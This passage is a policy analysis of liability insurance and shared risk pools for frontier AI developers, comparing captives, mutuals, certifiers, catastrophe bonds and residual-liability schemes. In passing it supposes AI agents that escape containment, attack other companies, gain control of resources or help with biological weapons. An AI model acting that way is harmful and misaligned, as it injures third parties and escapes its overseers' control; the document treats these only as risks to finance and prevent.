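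A captive can satisfy a law meant only to make sure that victims get paid, provided it holds enough assets and its parent can't withdraw them. But if the law is meant to add outside scrutiny, a captive defeats that purpose, so Trout would bar pure captives. He also worries that smaller developers would have to pay very high prices for cover while Google and Microsoft, which already have captives, insured themselves.

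A complete ban may be unnecessary. Captives can buy reinsurance, and a reinsurer that covered most of the loss would have its own reason to inspect. A rule could let captives pay the first part of a claim and require outside insurers to cover the rest.

A mutual owned by several developers would also be more independent than a captive, because no single member would control its board and each would help pay for the others' accidents. But members might be reluctant to reveal their safety problems to competitors. Trout notes that insurers are exempt from much of US federal antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a rival arbitrarily.

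### Who should choose and pay the certifier

Several American proposals would have private bodies check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organizations to audit them and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such bodies. Their approval would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it.

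Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay these certifiers. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated. A certifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Governments could revoke a lax certifier's license, but they would need technical expertise to do so, and the reason for using private certifiers was that governments lack it.

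Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which charges manufacturers for testing and whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that the laboratory was backed at its start in 1894 by fire insurers, who lost money if it approved something dangerous. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because their customers want products that won't hurt them. An AI agent that attacks another company may harm neither its developer nor its user, so customers put less pressure on developers to prevent such attacks.

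Weil would replace the developer's choice of certifier with compulsory liability insurance:

1. The law sets a minimum amount of cover for frontier developers and gives them no immunity in return.
2. The government licenses insurers and checks their solvency and conduct, but does not judge AI models.
3. The insurer assesses the developer, using its own specialists or an evaluator that it hires, and sets a premium for one year.
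4. The policy can require the developer to fix safety problems. A new frontier training run, a release of model weights or capabilities beyond those already evaluated would trigger a fresh assessment.
5. Insurers must disclose their risk assessments and are liable for false ones. Public oversight continues for extreme risks that the premium does not reflect.

For moderate losses, an insurer has more to lose financially than a certifier from underestimating a risk. Suppose an assessment puts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim at 1% when it is really 2%. An insurer that relied on the assessment loses an expected $5 million a year, while a paid certifier loses nothing unless someone discovers the mistake.

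For extreme losses, the difference nearly disappears. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million a year, but an insurer with a $500 million limit expects to pay only $50,000 of that. Weil accepts that premiums will hardly reflect such risks. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any one developer's catastrophe, with government support for still larger losses.

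His proposal has weaknesses even for moderate losses. Developers would still choose their insurers, so they would tend to pick whichever one most underestimated the risk, which is the winner's curse. The government would also still face the technical questions, because it would need some estimate of rare losses to check whether an insurer holds enough money to cover them.

Insurers would also have to supply far more cover than they do now. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is reasonable when the premium is high because the developer is careless, but less so when it is high because insurers are short of capital.

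On extreme risks, Weil answers that the same precautions, such as better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. This argument is plausible for stolen models and escaped agents, which can cause small accidents before large ones. It is less reassuring for dangers that don't also cause smaller accidents, because no ordinary claim would alert the insurer to them.

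## Proposals for a frontier AI pool, tested step by step

Nobody has yet built a pool for frontier developers' liability, but in 2025 and 2026 lawyers, insurers and AI researchers published five main proposals for one or for something that would serve the same purpose. The proposals differ mostly on who should pay for a loss too large for ordinary insurers and whether the money must be in place before the accident.

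### Five proposals

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposed three tiers: developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a shared risk pool, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. In a version posted that April, *Reinsuring AI* (2025) limits the industry pool to recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. This is a questionable role for the pool because ordinary insurers are likely to cover more of those losses anyway as the market grows. If the pool stops there, taxpayers would also start paying at a level of losses that nuclear plant owners would still cover themselves. Stetler cites flood insurance as one precedent, but the federal flood program's debt makes it a discouraging one.

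*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Nothing would be collected in advance. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which use money from surviving insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, using a formula that might consider its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman expects developers to watch one another more closely if they could have to pay for each other's mistakes. He also expects them to form mutuals to reduce the financial impact, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete.

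Trout proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He wants a single specialized insurer for all of them, ideally a mutual, and doesn't expect one to form unless the law pushes developers into it. He keeps the requirement narrow because, if it also covered everyday harms, many insurers could share the business in small policies, and few of them would have much reason to employ AI safety engineers. A pool of insurers, like the one behind American Nuclear Insurers, could fill the same role with outside capital. It would cost developers more in ordinary years, but the money for claims wouldn't come from companies that an AI accident had just damaged.

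Catastrophe bonds raise the money from investors. The version in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would work like this:

1. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is the equivalent of a premium. The coupon is lower for developers that score well on an independent index of safety practices.
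3. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money pays claims and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds a margin of four to six times that, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers paying $10 million a year each would then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2% is a guess, since there are no claims to calculate it from.

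Defining the catastrophe is also hard. Paying when a court awards damages would be accurate but slow, while paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be fast but might trigger the bond when nobody was hurt. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after the measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability. An accident that triggered the bond would probably also push down the price of AI shares, which is a further worry for investors. They could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

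*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is the broadest of the five. It proposes an AI insurance "stack" of eight functions, from collecting incident data to handling claims, that insurers would build together. It predicts that the stack would let businesses buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. For catastrophes, it suggests exploring a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, shared residual liability and a government backstop above private insurance. It estimates that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that governments would supply most of the money for losses above about $50 billion.

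The blueprint leaves the size of each layer open. CSIS says it sketches about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the blueprint's chapter on catastrophes gives figures like these only for nuclear plants, and its diagram of AI cover is labeled as illustrative. Trout is also the blueprint's lead author, so its discussion of a mutual is not independent support for Trout's plan.

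| Proposal | Who pays | When | Up to what sum | Basis of the price | Test most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers (Stetler) | Private insurers, then the industry pool, then taxpayers | Premiums before a loss, federal money after it | Whatever limits lawmakers choose | Insurers' assessments and safety standards | Self-sustaining |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The other frontier developers | After the developer at fault runs out of money | All the damages it can't pay | A formula for each developer's riskiness | Sound |
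| Industry-owned insurer (Trout) | A few major developers | Premiums before a loss, and calls after it if the rules allow | The limit in its contract | The insurer's own inspection of each member | Affordable |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Investors, in return for developers' coupons | Before a loss | $350–500 million at first | Expected loss plus a large margin, adjusted for safety | Affordable |
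| Insurance stack (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*) | Insurers, developers, investors and government | Before and after a loss | Billions for businesses using AI agents; open for catastrophes | Tests of each system, its safeguards and its use | Self-sustaining |

Of these proposals, catastrophe bonds are the most reliable source of the money they promise, because it is set aside before an accident. But $500 million in bonds would cover only about 3% of a $15 billion loss. Friedman's plan could raise far more without charging developers anything in years without an accident, provided they can pay after one happens.

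### Raising $15 billion from six developers

Suppose a law made six developers responsible for $15 billion after an accident, about what American reactor owners would together owe after a nuclear accident. Each developer's equal share would be $2.5 billion. If the developer at fault were insolvent, the other five would each owe $3 billion.

| | Six developers | 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Total assessment | $15 billion | $15 billion |
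| Each member's share | $2.5 billion | $158 million |
| Share if one member can't pay and the others cover it | $3 billion | About $160 million |
| Increase | 20% | 1% |

The comparison makes the nuclear scheme look slightly better than it is, because some companies own many reactors. Even so, one owner's bankruptcy would hardly change what the others have to pay, whereas among six developers, one bankruptcy could cause another.

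The richest developers could pay easily. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so $3 billion would take about 2% of it. A start-up with $2 billion in the bank would go bankrupt over an accident it had nothing to do with, and the remaining four would owe $3.75 billion each. Seven yearly installments of about $357 million each might save the start-up, but the six developers would then raise only $2.1 billion in the first year, and someone would have to lend the rest to pay victims on time.

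A risk-based formula would help small developers. If the smallest had a 3% share, it would owe $450 million instead of $2.5 billion. But the formula would also put the largest share on the developer most likely to cause the accident. If a developer with a 30% share failed, the others' bills would rise by 43%, compared with 20% under equal shares.

Friedman's plan would often collect less than this example suggests. In its basic form, the other developers pay only after the one at fault has paid all it can. If Anthropic caused a $15 billion accident, it could pay all of it and the others would owe nothing. Residual liability would matter mainly when a poorer developer caused the accident or when the damages were enormous. If the damages were $200 billion, Anthropic might pay $130 billion, leaving each of the other five owing $14 billion, more than some of them could pay. The plan therefore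 looks sound for losses in the tens of billions but doubtful for losses in the hundreds of billions.

The same $15 billion would cost more in quiet years under the other designs. A mutual that could call for ten times its premium, as the nuclear property mutual can, would need about $227 million a year from each of the six developers, but it could return most of that after a year without claims. Catastrophe bonds at 10% to 14% would cost each developer $250 million to $350 million a year, which investors would keep. Investors would also have to buy 30 times the amount of bonds in AI Frontiers' highest estimate for the first issue.

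### When one flaw affects several members

Six companies can share risk well only if their accidents are unrelated. If each has a 1% chance of an accident every year and the accidents are independent, all six would have one in the same year about once in a trillion years. If one accident in ten comes from a flaw that all six models share, all six would have an accident in the same year about once in a thousand years. The flaw might be in software they all use or in a training method copied from one another.

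Suppose the flaw hits three of the six and each accident does $15 billion of damage. If all six stay solvent, each owes $7.5 billion. If the three at fault fail, the other three owe $15 billion each, six times what they had planned for.

A ceiling would protect the members, but victims' compensation would then depend on how the contract defines an event. With a ceiling of $15 billion per event, victims receive a third of their damages if the shared flaw counts as one event, but the pool owes all $45 billion if each developer's accident counts separately. Lawyers will fight over which definition applies unless the contract specifies it in advance.

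Members' finances would also suffer together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched, and warns that a catastrophic failure could set off a wave of selling. Even a developer whose own models had not failed might then struggle to raise cash for its assessment.

The cause of harm can also be hard to trace. A reactor leak has an obvious source, but the blogger aashishreddy points out that a model might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. To separate a model's fault from a customer's, investigators may need to rerun the same requests on the model alone and check the customer's instructions and data. They can do that only if the developer and the customer have both kept detailed logs, so the pool should require both to keep them.

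CSIS recommends that Congress specify the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event before creating any backstop. It cites as a warning the $1.4 billion dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, which was settled in January 2024. An AI pool that took as long to decide whether it covered an accident would do little to help the people injured.

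### Which developers must join

A compulsory pool needs a legal test of membership, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers a draft of one. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the past three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

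Both conditions have to hold, which would be a mistake in a pool. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on models and sold almost nothing would count as neither large nor very large, although it might be the developer least able to pay for an accident. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would include the start-up because it applies to makers of very large models with either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion.

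The House bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. That protects small firms from new burdens. But if better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those developers could drop out of the pool, and only Congress could bring them back.

#### Open-weight models

A developer that sells access to its model can cut off that access after an accident, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Future of Life Institute proposes keeping developers liable for five years after they release weights, while commercial liability policies usually run for one year. Weil's plan for a fresh assessment at release would help set the premium, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep paying premiums for the full five years.

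A pool could charge for all five years on the day of release. If the release adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a $5 billion claim, the charge would be $50 million before any cost of capital. One objection is that this would discourage open releases, which let outsiders study models and build on them cheaply. That objection is fair for models well behind the frontier, which the pool could exempt. It is much weaker for a model that could do billions of dollars of damage, because somebody bears that risk whether or not the developer pays for it.

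#### Foreign models

Congress could make membership in the pool a condition of selling AI services in the United States. Such a condition can be powerful, as it is in shipping, where nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. According to CSIS, Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012 after the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for the tankers carrying them.

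Unlike a tanker, which has to dock, a foreign model can reach Americans as downloaded weights without its developer selling them anything, and the developer may have no American assets for a court to seize. The pool could pay victims of such models itself, as some countries do for people hit by uninsured drivers, but its members would have good reason to resist paying for accidents at companies they can neither inspect nor expel. A separate public fund would be fairer. If Congress doesn't want one, the law should at least make clear that these victims have no cover.

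### Whether rivals can share safety data

Members would have to tell the pool about failures they may not want competitors to know about. They may also worry about competition law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove any doubt, he would write an exemption into the law that creates the scheme.

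The exemption should be narrow. Exchanging reports of near misses helps every developer prevent accidents and does little harm to customers. An agreement to delay new models might also prevent accidents, but it would limit competition, and companies could have commercial reasons for wanting it. A regulator should have to approve that kind of agreement separately.

Other industries have shared this sort of information. Researchers on the Closed Claims Project studied insurers' records of malpractice claims against anesthesiologists and used them to develop new safety measures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits these measures with helping to reduce deaths sharply. American pilots report near misses to a NASA system that removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties.

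CSIS proposes copying the pilots' system for AI. It argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than software flaws, because attackers can't use a report that a model invented a medical code. This is true of everyday errors but less so of a frontier developer's worst incidents, since a report on how somebody got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. The pool's own engineers should therefore see the full details, and other members should see only what they need to fix the problem.

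Developers will also ask whether victims' lawyers can obtain the reports. CSIS wants to bar the reports from use in lawsuits. Without protection, developers will report less, but blanket protection could hide the best evidence from people with valid claims. One compromise would protect the reports but leave the original logs available to the court.

### Whether a pool shuts out new developers

If the law requires cover and today's developers own the only insurer, they can decide who enters the industry. They might charge a newcomer too much, or demand tests that only a large company can run. They would also have honest reasons to be strict, since a newcomer's accident could cost them billions. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether strict terms were meant to limit risk or to keep out competitors.

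Few start-ups could pay the $227 million a year in the mutual example, so cost alone could keep newcomers out. The nuclear mutual also requires an investment-grade credit rating or collateral. Friedman suggests scaling contributions to risk, with basic cover for members that meet minimum safety standards and more for those that exceed them. That would work for a small company with a modest model. But a small company with an extremely capable model is as dangerous as a large one and less able to pay, so a discount for its size would leave the victims who most need the pool with the least protection.

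Congress could deal with much of this in the pool's charter by requiring the pool to admit any developer that meets published conditions, giving independent directors a majority on the board, and letting rejected applicants appeal to a regulator. If Congress also wants more competition among developers, it could openly pay part of a newcomer's premium. The flood program's experience suggests that this would be cheaper and easier to control than making the pool undercharge.

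### Whether shared payment invites carelessness

The main safeguard in Friedman's plan is that the developer at fault pays until it can pay no more, so its whole value works as a deductible. He is not sure this is always wise, because a failed developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous company. He considers letting the other developers pay before it fails, perhaps at an official's discretion. But every developer in trouble would claim to deserve that, and the official would have to decide in the middle of a disaster. He also suggests that the others' payments could be loans, which is better because the company could survive and would still bear the cost.

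He also argues that the danger partly corrects itself, since developers who expect their rivals to become careless have more reason to police them. To do that, they must be able to see what their rivals are doing and have some way to stop it. Shared liability alone did not lead reactor owners to police one another, and they organized only after Three Mile Island.

The government's layer raises the same worry on a larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* answers that governments carry part of this risk anyway. If they commit in advance, they can ask for premiums, better security and more disclosure in return. They could also give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, drawn from classified tests such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. This is a good argument for a government backstop, provided that governments charge for it and set conditions.

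CSIS proposes that the backstop cover losses beyond what industry money can pay, as it does for nuclear plants. Congress would prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages as data on losses accumulate. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private certification of AI, funded the CSIS study, which is a more obvious reason for caution about the study's advice on certifiers than about the backstop.

Some experts doubt that a backstop is necessary. In May 2026, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and said a specialized market should develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing. But if the backstop is provided free, taxpayers carry the risk every year,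 even if no claim ever comes. The stronger reply is that cyber insurers limited or excluded catastrophes, so the growth of their market is little evidence that insurers would cover catastrophes caused by AI.

### Whether licensing and testing should come first

An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams argues that prevention should come before insurance. Liability, insurance and compensation funds only work if money can make up for the harm afterwards, which it can't do for an existential catastrophe. The essay therefore calls for federal licenses, independent testing before release, and a power to pause training or deployment regardless of any computing contract. A license would also require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms."

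This is right about harms that nobody could compensate. A pool can't pay for them, and if its cover stops at $15 billion, its premium will hardly reflect them. The history of nuclear power also supports the order. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, under federal license, and passed the Price-Anderson Act three years later.

The usual objection is that the government lacks the expertise. Weil thinks legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the developers do, and Friedman warns that the technology changes before officials finish writing rules for it. Both points are strong arguments against detailed technical rules, but weaker ones against a simple power to stop the release of a model that has failed an agreed test.

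Licensing would also make a pool easier to run. The government would have a list of the developers that must join, and a developer that stopped paying could lose its license. Congress could create both in one law, without finishing the whole licensing system first. The pool would then refuse to cover any model that had not been through basic tests.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

None of the best-known American proposals of 2026 appears to require developers to carry liability insurance. Weil wrote in July that the FRONTIER Act would have to be amended to add such a requirement. Baker Botts's summary of Anthropic's draft bill lists testing, safety plans and outside evaluation among the main duties, but not insurance.

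California State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would make major developers devote a share of their research to safety and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The state's existing law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law does not focus on making these companies liable for harm.

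Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Senators had been discussing a duty of care and government auditors, but President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). A compulsory pool therefore looks unlikely soon.

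Amending the FRONTIER Act would be the quickest way to create one, because the Act already defines the developers and licenses organizations to check them. But it would achieve little without clear liability. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance no longer tracks the risk if companies aren't held liable, for example because of safe harbors or weak enforcement.

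Official research is missing too. CSIS notes that no institution, including the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, has a national map of which AI losses American businesses can insure. State regulators already hold many of the filings needed to make one. Making this map would be a cheap first step and would help Congress decide where a pool should start paying.

### What to fix in law and what to leave adjustable

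The law should settle in advance who owes what after an accident, because agreement will be hard to reach once billions of dollars are at stake. It should also allow the numbers that depend on evidence to be revised. Legal limits on prices have made mistakes harder to correct in Washington's long-term care fund and the federal flood program.

Fix before the pool opens:

1. Who is liable, whether victims must prove fault, and whether any exemption removes the claims the pool is meant to pay.
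2. Which events count, who certifies them and by what deadline, and whether a flaw shared by several models is one event or several.
3. Which developers must join, with a test that catches high spending as well as high revenue.
4. The most the pool can owe for one event and in one year, the order in which each layer pays, and what happens to claims above the ceiling.
5. Each member's share, the most it can owe in a year, and who covers a member that defaults.
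6. A government loan to pay victims while installments come in, with a written schedule for repaying it.
7. How long a developer stays covered after releasing weights, and who pays if it closes.
8. Open admission, an independent majority on the board, and a right of appeal.
9. Which safety information members may share under competition law, and which records victims can use in court.
10. The basis of the government's fee for any backstop, and a rule for shrinking the backstop as private cover grows.
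11. Who pays outstanding claims if the pool closes.

Leave adjustable, with published reasons for each change:

- Premiums, and the weight that each measure of risk carries in the formula.
- The computing and spending thresholds, which the regulator should be able to lower as well as raise.
- Security, testing and logging requirements, which may need to change several times a year.
- The amount of cash the pool keeps ready.
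- Deductibles, as long as each member could pay its own after a bad year.
- The point at which the pool takes over from ordinary insurers, which should rise as they offer higher limits.
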